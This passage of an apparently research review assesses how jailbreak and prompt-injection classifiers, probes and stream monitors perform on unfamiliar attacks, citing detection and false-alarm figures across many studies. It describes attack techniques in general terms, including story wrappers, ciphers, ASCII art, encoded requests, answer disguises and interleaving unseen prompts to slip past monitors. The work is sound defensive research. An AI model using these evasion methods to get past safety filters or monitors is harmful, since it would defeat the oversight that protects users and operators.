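Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on some kinds of prompt that were in the training data and some that weren't. The table compares three probes with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attention probe, unlike the linear probe, learns which tokens to weight more heavily. The windowed probe, which the researchers chose for further tests, applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

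| Test prompts | In probe training? | Linear probe | Attention probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks, missed | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks, missed | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks, missed | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Existing jailbreaks, missed | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming, missed | No | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
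| Harmless security questions, flagged | Yes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | Yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts, flagged | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Training on a kind of attack did not guarantee good detection of it. The training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short attacks, and the windowed probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks.

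A better design can sometimes replace more varied training data, as it did for long prompts. The attention probe averages over all tokens, so a harmful request buried in a huge amount of code has little effect on its score. The windowed probe uses the highest-scoring window, which can still be the one containing the request. Switching to it reduced the share of missed long attacks from 87.9% to 3.0%, without any long prompts in training. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced the share to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The new design worked because the researchers understood why the old probes failed, but nobody can know this about an attack that doesn't exist yet.

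Surprisingly, two of the probes missed fewer of the test set's short attacks when those attacks were wrapped in known jailbreaks than when they were plain. The probes may have been reacting to the jailbreak text itself, and the test had no harmless requests wrapped in the same jailbreaks to check this.

Attacks from automated red teaming were much harder to detect. Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each attack inside a story, and an automated judge checked whether the answer was still harmful. The windowed probe missed 42.5% of these prompts. A version that takes the highest-scoring single tokens instead of windows missed 23.0%, but flagged more ordinary long prompts (1.9% instead of 1.2%). Testing only on existing jailbreaks would have suggested that the probes catch nearly all attacks in unfamiliar wrappers.

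### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade handles most prompts with a classifier that needs little compute and the rest with one that needs more. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and passes those in between to Gemini.

Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. The weighting counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. However, the error bars are wide and overlap. The researchers also report only the overall gain, which could come from unfamiliar attacks, borderline security questions or both.

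A cascade can help with an unfamiliar attack only if the probe gives it an uncertain score. If the probe confidently scores a new kind of story as harmless, the story never reaches the language model. Reducing the lower threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also send more prompts to the language model, which uses more compute than the probe.

Cunningham and colleagues found another benefit of using two kinds of classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was never in the training data, averaging the scores of a probe and a small fine-tuned classifier let fewer attacks through than averaging the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers. The probe and fine-tuned classifier also had less correlated scores, so they were less likely to make the same mistakes. All the classifiers learned from the same kind of data, so the gain didn't require a wider range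 of attacks. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the test data, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and fine-tuned classifier.

### Learning the manipulations behind attacks

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* lists 21 meta-operations, or basic manipulations, such as replacing words, translating text or nesting one scenario inside another. Unlike the other systems in this section, its defence trains the answering model itself. The model writes out how a prompt might be hiding a harmful request before it decides whether to refuse.

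The study's finding that unseen attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time comes from the larger of its two experiments. That experiment's training data draws on thirteen attack methods, and its test includes four methods published later. The table shows the average success rate of these four against the model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Success of unseen attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| Worked examples of the analysis | 24.6% |
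| The same, then standard reinforcement learning | 14.9% |
| The same, with a bonus for naming new manipulations | 4.2% |

The last figure comes from the study's main results because the matching row in its comparison of training stages repeats another model's numbers.

The reinforcement learning stage used attack methods that the worked examples did not, so its benefit could come from the extra variety, the different kind of training or both. The bonus is more interesting because it rewards the model for looking beyond the 21 known manipulations and apparently requires no additional attacks. Refusals of harmless prompts that look toxic fell from 15.1% to 8.2%, so the model didn't improve simply by refusing more.

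"Unseen" describes the four methods only loosely, because one of them appears to rely on reversing text, which is among the 21 manipulations. That method was still the most successful of the four, so having reversal on the list didn't make the attack easy to stop.

The smaller experiment trained on some of five attack methods and tested on the rest. Training on a method that nests scenarios together with one that disguises requests as code was especially effective. Training on automated rewriting and text reversal helped less. The study's explanation is a shared underlying strategy. This fits one of the test attacks, which also hides a request in a structured task.

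Some of this difference may simply reflect which attacks were used for testing, since each choice of training attacks leaves a different test set. The better training pair was tested on automated rewriting, by far the weakest attack, with a 30% success rate against the unprotected model. Before any training, the three test attacks for that pair had an average success rate of 71%, compared with 87% for the worse pair's test attacks. A fair comparison would test every choice on the same attacks.

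### Reading a policy or judging the answer

The comparisons only partly support the idea that a classifier depends less on known wrappers when it reasons from a written policy. Such reasoning could help it identify the underlying request in a prompt.

Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned classifiers with prompted versions of a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One version received only instructions, one reasoned step by step, and one also received 32 labelled examples. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more held-out attacks than any prompted version and increased refusals of ordinary traffic the least. At least for models of early 2025, training on varied attacks worked better than reasoning from a policy.

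The Gemini results from 2026 are more mixed. The prompted model missed half as many of the story-based attacks as the windowed probe, but more than three times as many of the existing jailbreaks. It also flagged twice as many harmless security questions. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternative sets of instructions, but none reduced both missed attacks and false alarms compared with the original. A prompted model may therefore have an advantage on new wrappers, but the advantage is not uniform and can come with more false alarms.

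Such a model also depends partly on known wrappers. Sharma and colleagues wrote instructions that specifically warn about fictional role-play, harmless-looking filler and code words. Those warnings are useful, but an attack of one of these types is then not completely new to the classifier.

The evidence is better for classifiers that judge the model's answers, which can look familiar even when the prompt does not. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, these output classifiers did better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest two reasons. The held-out techniques changed the prompts, so the answers could still look familiar. These attacks also tended to make the answers worse, and a garbled answer may look suspicious. The second reason is less encouraging, because a better attack would leave the answer intact.

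Attackers can also disguise answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on the GPQA benchmark, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49.0% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Because the loss varies so much, attackers can look for disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier was designed to catch such disguises. It needed no special training, because an ordinary input classifier worked when applied to the whole exchange. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that, for more than five of eight harmful questions, got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

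| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally strong, a difference at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence, lowering that probability to about 4%, but the calculation treats attempts as independent and ignores changes in the protected model, the questions and the rewards. Experts outside the reward program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed automated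 tools and considerable effort.

A classifier that judges answers therefore seems to depend less on known prompt wrappers, but it then has to detect answers disguised in new ways.

### More families or more prompts?

The theory predicts that adding new attack families to the training data should help more than adding prompts from old ones. Several results fit this. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available data and found that using more did not improve it. But a linear probe has little capacity, and the fine-tuned classifiers of Sharma and colleagues did benefit from more data. Sharma and colleagues' transformation experiment also favours variety, but it varied rewriting techniques rather than whole attack strategies.

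The smaller meta-operations experiment suggests that which families are in the training data may matter as much as how many there are. Adding a family can also make a detector catch fewer attacks from other families, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues added references for one family to the detector MTK. Generating hundreds of variants of one observed jailbreak adds many prompts but no new strategy.

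None of the studies cited here has separated the effect of the number of attack families from the effect of the number of prompts while also controlling for how similar the training families are to the test families. One could do this by training classifiers on 12,000 attacks divided among 4, 12 or 48 families, with the same harmless prompts and held-out families. A second set of classifiers would be trained on 12 families, with the number of prompts per family varied. Both parts would need many random selections of training families, because otherwise the benefit of including one family that happens to resemble the test attacks could be mistaken for a general benefit of variety.

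## How do existing filters perform on prompts they could not have seen?

A developer can test generalization by leaving an attack family out of a classifier's training data. Someone choosing among finished classifiers usually can't tell which families were left out, because few developers publish everything they trained on. They can instead test on newly written prompts, or on prompts that appeared after the training data. In such tests, some classifiers lose most of their accuracy and others lose almost none. Much of the difference comes from other things that changed besides the prompts being new.

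### Are the prompts new, or just ambiguous?

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, at 6.5 points. Young suggests that some classifiers may have been trained on the public prompts, and argues that buyers should judge classifiers mainly by how well they generalize.

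These gaps overstate the loss for several classifiers, because accuracy also counts harmless prompts and the two sets contain very different shares of them. The study states a total of 1,445 prompts, but its listed sources add up to 1,545. The reported accuracies are consistent with 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, so 100 of the listed harmless prompts were probably not tested. If so, harmless prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that accepted everything would then score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, even though it detected no attacks in either.

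Subtracting the harmless prompts gives approximate detection rates. The table shows ranges because Young does not report how each classifier did on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Classifier | Reported gap, points | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught | Harmless prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 84–85% | 37–44% | 92% |
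| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% | 90% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% | 94% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% | 96% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% | 64% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% | 66% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets, so its 26-point gap comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. The mix can't explain the results of the three classifiers that did best on public attacks, which each lost at least 31 points of detection. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has a small gap because it caught only about half of the attacks in either set, and it also wrongly flagged a third of the harmless prompts. A small gap is a poor reason to choose a classifier, since one that guessed at random would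 have no gap in detection.

The new prompts are also much subtler. Many present a request as business or academic research, and some of Young's examples look like ordinary questions, such as which household chemicals not to mix. If a classifier accepts one of these borderline questions, the error rates count it as a missed attack. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but the classifiers' developers may have used a different definition of an attack.

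The results also depend on how the models were prompted and scored. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and accepted 12.5%, so more than a third of its replies apparently contained no verdict that the scoring program could read. ShieldGemma-2B's overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template used to present the prompts. The small sample is less of a problem, because the margin of error on 145 prompts is about 8 points, far too little to account for Qwen3Guard's loss. However, Young acknowledges a possible bias toward attack styles expected to succeed.

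*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The UK AI Security Institute supported the work with a grant, and no classifier vendor was among the authors. The main test of plain requests has 1,100 clearly harmful prompts and 300 clearly harmless ones. At most 40% of the harmful prompts came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote or generated the rest. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Even if every harmful prompt it missed was new, it caught at least 91% of the new ones.

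Newness alone therefore can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's collapse in Young's test. Part of it might come from how the two studies scored "controversial", the classifier's label between "safe" and "unsafe". Waibl and colleagues counted this label as harmful, and detection would have been 82.3% if they hadn't. Young's description of the scoring mentions only the other two labels. Subtle prompts would presumably be labeled "controversial" more often, so how that label is scored could matter even more for them.

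Young's results still show that good classifiers can do much worse on subtle requests than on the public prompts that developers use to advertise them. However, the study can't separate the effects of unfamiliar wording, memorised benchmarks and disputed labels.

### From a perfect score to zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop in tests of ProtectAI v2, the prompt-injection detector that Li and Liu also examined. The detector's F1 score was 1.000 on 50 prompts generated by a language model, which partly overlap with publicly known attacks, and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues, who tested the detector while developing a rival product, treat the drop as evidence of memorisation.

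The F1 score depends on the number of attacks caught (TP), harmless prompts flagged (FP) and attacks missed (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A score of zero means that the detector caught none of the harmful prompts, and it flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, so it accepted nearly everything. The mismatch between the detector's task and this test explains the result better than contamination does. The harmful half of this JailbreakBench set consists of plain requests, such as for a phishing email, with no injected instructions. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the detector detects prompt injections but not jailbreaks, so accepting these requests is roughly what one would expect. Another detector in the comparison, built to recognise jailbreaks, caught only 8% of the requests, presumably because they have no jailbreak wrapper. Llama-3.1-8B,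 a general-purpose model prompted to act as a classifier, caught 91% and flagged 8% of the harmless prompts.

The zero also can't be the detector's best F1 score over all thresholds, although the paper's comparison labels it that way. Half of the prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.667. The zero must come from one fixed threshold. The paper's own detector reached 0.714 at its best threshold, where it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts.

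ProtectAI v2 does perform much worse on some unfamiliar data, even on injections, the attacks it was built to detect. Protect AI reports that it caught 99.7% of attacks among 20,000 prompts from datasets outside its training data, but Li and Liu measured 48.6% on their attacks. astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* reports that ProtectAI v2 caught 36.7% of attacks in the Deepset injection dataset, and 81.7% after further training on Deepset. Waibl and colleagues found that LLM Guard, a Protect AI toolkit that can use ProtectAI v2, caught 40.3% of Deepset's attacks but 85.4% of those in another injection dataset. Deepset's unusual labels may again explain some of the missed attacks.

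### Test prompts in the training data

Contamination does happen, though it isn't needed to explain the zero. Protect AI's list of permissively licensed training datasets for its detector includes a public jailbreak collection that Young used for testing and part of XSTest, the set of safe questions with alarming words. Training on such data is a reasonable way to build a good detector, but a high score on either set would then be weak evidence of how this detector handles unfamiliar prompts.

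Contamination can also come from the language model on which a classifier is built. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which have had only general training on text, can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that are absent from their input. The paper does not cover safety benchmarks, but a safety classifier built on such a model could have been exposed to a test that its developer excluded from the classifier's own training data.

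Generating new test prompts with a language model doesn't fully solve the problem, because a classifier can have an advantage even on unpublished prompts. In a first run of BELLS-O, the small model Ministral 3B scored about 97%, far ahead of the other systems. A related Mistral model had generated some of the test prompts, and Waibl and colleagues suspected that Ministral was recognizing that model's style. After they had an unrelated model paraphrase the 380 synthetic harmful prompts, Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, a drop of about 33 prompts. No other system's score changed much.

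A better way to test for memorisation would be to reword public prompts without changing their meaning, then compare each classifier's results on the two versions. Both versions would be equally harmful, so a large drop on the reworded prompts would suggest that the classifier relied on the original wording. Young's comparison can't show this because the requests changed too, and Young accepts that it can't prove contamination.

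### New prompts built with known techniques

Waibl and colleagues also put 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests into new jailbreaks based on 13 published techniques. The table compares the results with detection on an older public collection of real jailbreaks, which also supplied some of Young's prompts. The 18% figure is calculated from the results for each technique.

| Classifier | Old public jailbreaks caught | New jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests flagged in the new wrappers |
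|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 93.1% | 18% | 12.9% |
| PIGuard | 91.8% | 53.5% | 52.3% |
| LLM Guard | 72.0% | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 97.5% | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 84.2% | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 73.6% | 83.4% | 4.4% |

The first four, all detectors built for jailbreaks or injections, did worse on the new prompts, while the general-purpose GPT models did as well or better. PIGuard and LLM Guard flagged harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate, so on this set they were responding to the wrappers and not to what the user wanted. Both would also miss nearly half of the jailbreak attempts, which is a problem even for an operator who wants to block every attempt and might accept the flagging of harmless requests.

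Most of Prompt Guard 2's drop in performance comes from particular techniques. It caught 69% of the prompts that use role-play, claimed authority and similar framings, which are probably the ones most like the old collection. It caught none of the encoded requests and less than 3% of those placed among harmless questions. New wording within a familiar family therefore reduced its performance much less than an unfamiliar family did, as the theory predicts. It also flagged 62% of the harmless requests with role-play and similar framings, so even the detections in that group depended largely on the framing rather than the request itself.

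A well-known technique can still be new to a classifier in practice. Researchers described jailbreaks that use ASCII art (pictures made of text characters) in 2024, yet the median detection rate across 19 systems was 11.6%. Only PIGuard and LLM Guard caught more than half of these prompts, but they also flagged 88% and 100%, respectively, of harmless requests written the same way. A model that can't read the picture can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as with a cipher it can't decode.

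The same benchmark offers some evidence on combined strategies, which the theory leaves open. Waibl and colleagues used a tool that layers basic techniques. When prompts used three or more techniques instead of one, the median detection rate rose from 58.9% to 78.8% for dedicated detectors and from 85.3% to 88.5% for prompted general-purpose models. Combinations seem to give a classifier more to recognise, but they also make harmless prompts look suspicious. The median false-positive rate rose from 51.7% to 76.6% for the dedicated detectors and from 2.8% to 23.2% for the general-purpose models. These figures are only a rough guide, because all the attacks came from ten requests and all the harmless prompts from one. The researchers also didn't check which combinations would work as jailbreaks.

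Prompted models had the best balance of detection and false alarms on jailbreaks, but they still flagged too many harmless prompts for most operators to accept. Their median false-positive rate was 14.2% across the three jailbreak sets that include harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 flagged 7.8% of the harmless requests in the new wrappers and 32.4% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, a public dataset. The rate should be lower in ordinary traffic, where fewer prompts resemble jailbreaks, but BELLS-O doesn't include real traffic to test this.

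### Why nine months of drift did so little damage

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector that Piet and colleagues tested missed 5.5% of jailbreaks after nine months without retraining, up from 0.2%. At a 1% rate, it missed 2.5% in the final month of the test. A detector built on a smaller language model missed 6.5% of jailbreaks over the whole test period at the 1% rate, compared with 2.0% for the original.

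These losses are far smaller than those in the tests on new prompts, partly because the record is repetitive. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks use only 76 wrappers, which appear about 39 times each on average, with different payloads. Piet and colleagues simulated ten uses a day, choosing wrappers that had many votes on a jailbreak website or were quickly gaining them. A wrapper that stayed popular could therefore keep appearing for months after the detector had learned it.

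The selection process also made the record more uniform. Piet and colleagues were studying jailbreaks that work with any request, so they excluded 1,036 role-play prompts written for a single purpose. They found 223 of the remaining jailbreaks by searching for phrases common in known ones, then checked them by hand. This is a sensible way to build a clean dataset, but it favours jailbreaks that resemble earlier ones.

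A low miss rate over all traffic can also hide near-total failure on new attacks. Let u be the share of attacks that are truly unfamiliar and m the share of those that the detector misses. If it still misses 0.2% of the familiar ones, then

overall miss rate = u × m + (1 − u) × 0.2%

Even with weekly retraining, Piet and colleagues' detector missed about 90% of prompts from two automated families absent from the record. If the miss rate on unfamiliar attacks is 90%, an overall miss rate of 5.5% requires only about 6% of attacks to be unfamiliar. If most people copy old jailbreaks, the 5.5% drift figure is the better guide to how many attacks get through in total, but it is much less useful for predicting the success of an attacker who is looking for something new.

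The drift figure also doesn't cover adaptive attackers, who defeat many filters that pass fixed tests. Neves and colleagues cite one attack that got past Prompt Guard 2 every time.

The newest public record of jailbreaks with dates appears to be from Piet and colleagues, and it ends in December 2023. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) still relies on their work for evidence that detectors get worse over time. Companies that run large AI services could use their own traffic to measure how quickly a current classifier goes out of date, but outsiders have little data for this.

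## Can a system notice an unfamiliar attack and learn it from a few examples?

A classifier that misses most attacks from a new family can still be useful if its operator notices those attacks quickly and retrains it. Noticing them is harder than learning to block them, since published methods can block most further uses of a strategy after one or a few examples, even without the meta-training meant to speed up adaptation. A system can look for prompts that differ from known ones, but it will also flag unusual harmless prompts. It can also look for harmful answers, but this detects an attack strategy only after it has worked at least once.

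### Modelling what is normal

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained without any jailbreaks. It protects models that take images as well as text, and reads their activations in two stages.

1. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the model treats the input as unsafe. The researchers trained these classifiers on 100 pairs of harmless and plainly harmful requests, and kept the layers where accuracy was at least 90%.
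2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, learns to reproduce the resulting list of probabilities. It trains only on harmless inputs, 320 of them.

The score of a new input is the squared reconstruction error,

δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²

where S is its list of probabilities and Ŝ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. An input whose probabilities follow an unfamiliar pattern gives a large error. This works if a jailbreak changes the model's final output but leaves traces in earlier layers. In the tests, jailbroken inputs did look less unsafe than plain harmful requests at most layers, but more unsafe than harmless ones.

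Across five kinds of attack, AUROC averaged 0.9999 on each of three models and never fell below 0.9997 for any attack. The harmless inputs came from SEED-Bench, a set of questions about images. When Liang and colleagues replaced them with inputs from MM-Vet2, a more demanding set, the averages fell to between 0.968 and 0.982, and the lowest result fell to 0.891.

False alarms are a bigger problem than those high AUROCs suggest. Liang and colleagues set each threshold so that about 10% of a third harmless dataset exceeded it. On the model CogVLM, every attack scored above the threshold, and the reported F1 score implies that only about 1% of SEED-Bench inputs did. For MM-Vet2, the AUROC of 0.891 against one kind of attack means that a random MM-Vet2 input outscored a random attack of that kind 10.9% of the time. Since all those attacks were above the threshold, at least 10.9% of MM-Vet2 inputs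 were too. The true rate is probably much higher, because the average MM-Vet2 score was 0.080, about twice the threshold of 0.041. The average also exceeded the threshold on the other two models.

The detector depends mostly on its first stage, which produces the safety probabilities. When Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder raw activations instead, the average AUROC was between 0.151 and 0.483, worse than guessing. Unusual activations alone were therefore a poor sign of an attack. The full detector looks for unusual patterns in the safety probabilities, but hard, harmless questions, such as those in MM-Vet2, can produce these patterns too.

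It is also unclear whether near-perfect scores would carry over to text. The detector MTK and the linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had not been trained on jailbreaks either. Both missed most text attacks when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1% of real users' prompts.

### Looking for a pattern across several prompts

Ten odd prompts in a row are much stronger evidence of a new attack than one. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* introduces Persist-3, which monitors a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when no known source explains the recent ones. A source here means one attack method used against one model.

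1. For each known source, measure how far the new prompt's activations lie from that source's average, allowing for how spread out the source is.
2. Convert the distance into a p-value, using n stored prompts from the source: p = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1).
3. Take −log p as the evidence against that source, and average it over the last ten prompts.
4. Find the minimum of these averages across the known sources. It is high only if every known source is a poor match.
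5. Raise an alarm when the minimum is above a threshold for three consecutive prompts.

Suppose an operator knows two sources, role-play and optimized suffixes, and has stored 99 prompts from each. If 4 of the 99 role-play prompts lie at least as far from the role-play average as the new prompt does, then p = 5/100 and the evidence against role-play is −log 0.05 = 3.0. For actual role-play prompts, this evidence averages about 1.

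In the invented streams below, the attacker sends at least ten role-play prompts and then switches to either an unfamiliar cipher or optimized suffixes. The evidence against role-play is 1.0 for each role-play prompt, 3.5 for each cipher prompt, and 4.0 for each suffix prompt. The evidence against suffixes is 4.0, 3.0, and 1.0, respectively. The threshold is 2.4, close to the value in several of the real tests.

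| Prompts since the switch | Cipher: average against role-play | Cipher: average against suffixes | Cipher: minimum | Suffixes: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 3.40 | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 3.30 | 2.75 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 1.60 |

The cipher triggers an alarm at its eighth prompt. The switch to suffixes crosses the threshold only once, when the last ten prompts are half role-play and half suffixes and neither source alone fits them all. Requiring three crossings prevents a false alarm in this case. This rule also improves detection because it lets an operator lower the threshold without causing more false alarms. In a test on short streams, requiring three crossings instead of one raised detection from 20.7% to 46.7%.

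The main test used eleven attack sources and four models, leaving out one source at a time. Persist-3 correctly raised an alarm in 45.8% of streams that switched to the unseen source. SR-DKW, a detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, did so in 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source. Limiting SR-DKW to the last ten prompts cut its detection rate to 37.7%, so memory matters, although the two detectors also combine sources differently.

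However, SR-DKW's long memory makes it more prone to false alarms on long streams. In a follow-up, the researchers kept the thresholds fixed while increasing the stream length from 40 to 1,000 prompts. SR-DKW went from no false alarms to false alarms on 14.8% of streams, while Persist-3 stayed at or below 1.0%. An operator who prefers SR-DKW would have to set its threshold using streams as long as the ones it will monitor.

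Sources that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. A source's detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with its distance from its nearest known neighbour, partly because both depend on the same scores. The theory discussed earlier suggests that an ordinary classifier instead works best on attacks close to those it has trained on. The monitor and the classifier could therefore complement each other, except against attacks that are too similar to known ones for the monitor to flag and that the classifier also misses.

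An attacker can also hide unfamiliar prompts among familiar ones. When streams alternated between 12 prompts from known sources and 12 from unseen sources, Persist-3 detected 45% of the unseen stretches. With stretches of three prompts, it detected 8%, although 61% of streams still had at least one alarm during an unseen stretch.

To test whether such alarms add protection, the researchers combined them with two existing filters. After an alarm, the system escalates every later prompt in the stream, for example to a stricter review. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that each system blocked or escalated.

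| Filter | Filter alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains are 7 to 10 percentage points. They can't be negative, because extra alarms never unblock anything, so the number of prompts the operator has to escalate is more informative. For every 100 extra prompts escalated, the monitors caught five to eight more successful jailbreaks. This assumes that review always stops the harmful answer.

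The streams contained only attack prompts, so the tests don't show how often ordinary users would trigger an alarm. In practice, an operator would first have to separate likely attacks from other traffic and group them, perhaps by account. If the operator uses the existing filter to separate them, an attack the filter misses entirely never reaches the monitor.

### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

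Piet and colleagues tested a simple way to limit the drift in their ten-month record. People label the first month of prompts, and a classifier trains on them. Each week, the classifier labels the new prompts, adds them to the training data as if its labels were correct, and retrains.

Retraining the classifier each week on its own labels cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Weekly retraining on human labels did no better. Self-training works because the jailbreaks in the data change slowly, so each week's classifier labels the next week's prompts almost perfectly, and training on those labels helps it detect slightly newer attacks.

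Self-training works less well when there are few initial labels or updates are rare. With one week of human labels and a false-positive rate of 0.3%, a classifier that was never retrained caught 95.5% of jailbreaks. Weekly self-training raised this to 97.3%, but monthly self-training raised it to only 95.6%. If the classifier had been retrained on human labels instead, it would have caught 99.8% on either schedule.

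Retraining only on the most uncertain prompts to save computation also backfired. At a 1% false-positive rate, a classifier retrained on the most uncertain half of its data caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for one that was never retrained and 99.8% for one retrained on all the data. Uncertain prompts are the most informative, but they are also the most likely to have wrong labels.

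An entirely new attack family violates the method's central assumption. If the classifier misses 90% of the new attacks, as it did with two automated families, it adds the missed prompts to its training data as harmless examples. Weekly updates could then train it to classify these attacks as harmless.

### Checking whether a suspected wrapper works

Piet and colleagues built an active monitor to find attacks that self-training misses. The monitor tests what a jailbreak does, regardless of what it looks like.

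1. A moderation tool checks the model's answers, and the monitor examines only prompts that produced a harmful one.
2. A language model separates the prompt into a wrapper and a payload. It gets this right 95% of the time.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the wrapper, each asking for a different type of harm, and runs them on a small model.
4. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a jailbreak.

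Counting types of harm prevents the common mistake of treating a prompt as a reusable jailbreak when it isn't one. With some long prompts, the model ignores the substituted request and keeps answering the original one, so all ten answers are harmful but contain the same type of harm.

The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had produced a harmful answer in the two automated families, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained classifier. Most of its misses came from the second step, because the language model had trouble separating the wrapper from the payload when part of the prompt was gibberish. The monitor also can't confirm a jailbreak written for a single request, since it tests whether the wrapper works with other requests.

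By ordinary measures, the monitor was less accurate than the classifier, and its false-positive rate was 1%. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed ones to the classifier's training data. This division of labour seems right because the monitor can detect attacks unlike any known ones, although only after a harmful answer has been produced.

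### From one example to a thousand variants

The best-known early study of how much a classifier can learn from a newly found jailbreak is *RAPID RESPONSE*, by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024). They give a defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers, many-example prompts and gradual escalation. For each strategy, a language model then writes up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks with different harmful requests. The best of their five defences fine-tunes an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on these variants and on harmless prompts.

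This cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new attempts using the same strategies, and by 93.6% on variants the defence had not seen. When the classifier trained on repeated copies of the single example, 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 generated jailbreaks per strategy.

One alternative to fine-tuning had a language model write text-matching rules to catch the observed jailbreaks. The rules did nearly as well as fine-tuning against jailbreaks that used the same strategies, but their performance dropped much more on the unseen variants, presumably because they depended on exact wording.

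The 93.6% figure is for unseen variants of familiar attack families, since the defence had an example of all six strategies. For ciphers, it was trained on two codes and tested on a third. For many-example prompts, the variant contained more examples. These tests are useful because attackers often make small changes to get past an updated filter, but the variants are closer to the mildest kind of novelty than to an unfamiliar strategy. Measuring performance on an unfamiliar strategy would mean adapting the classifier to five strategies and testing it on the sixth.

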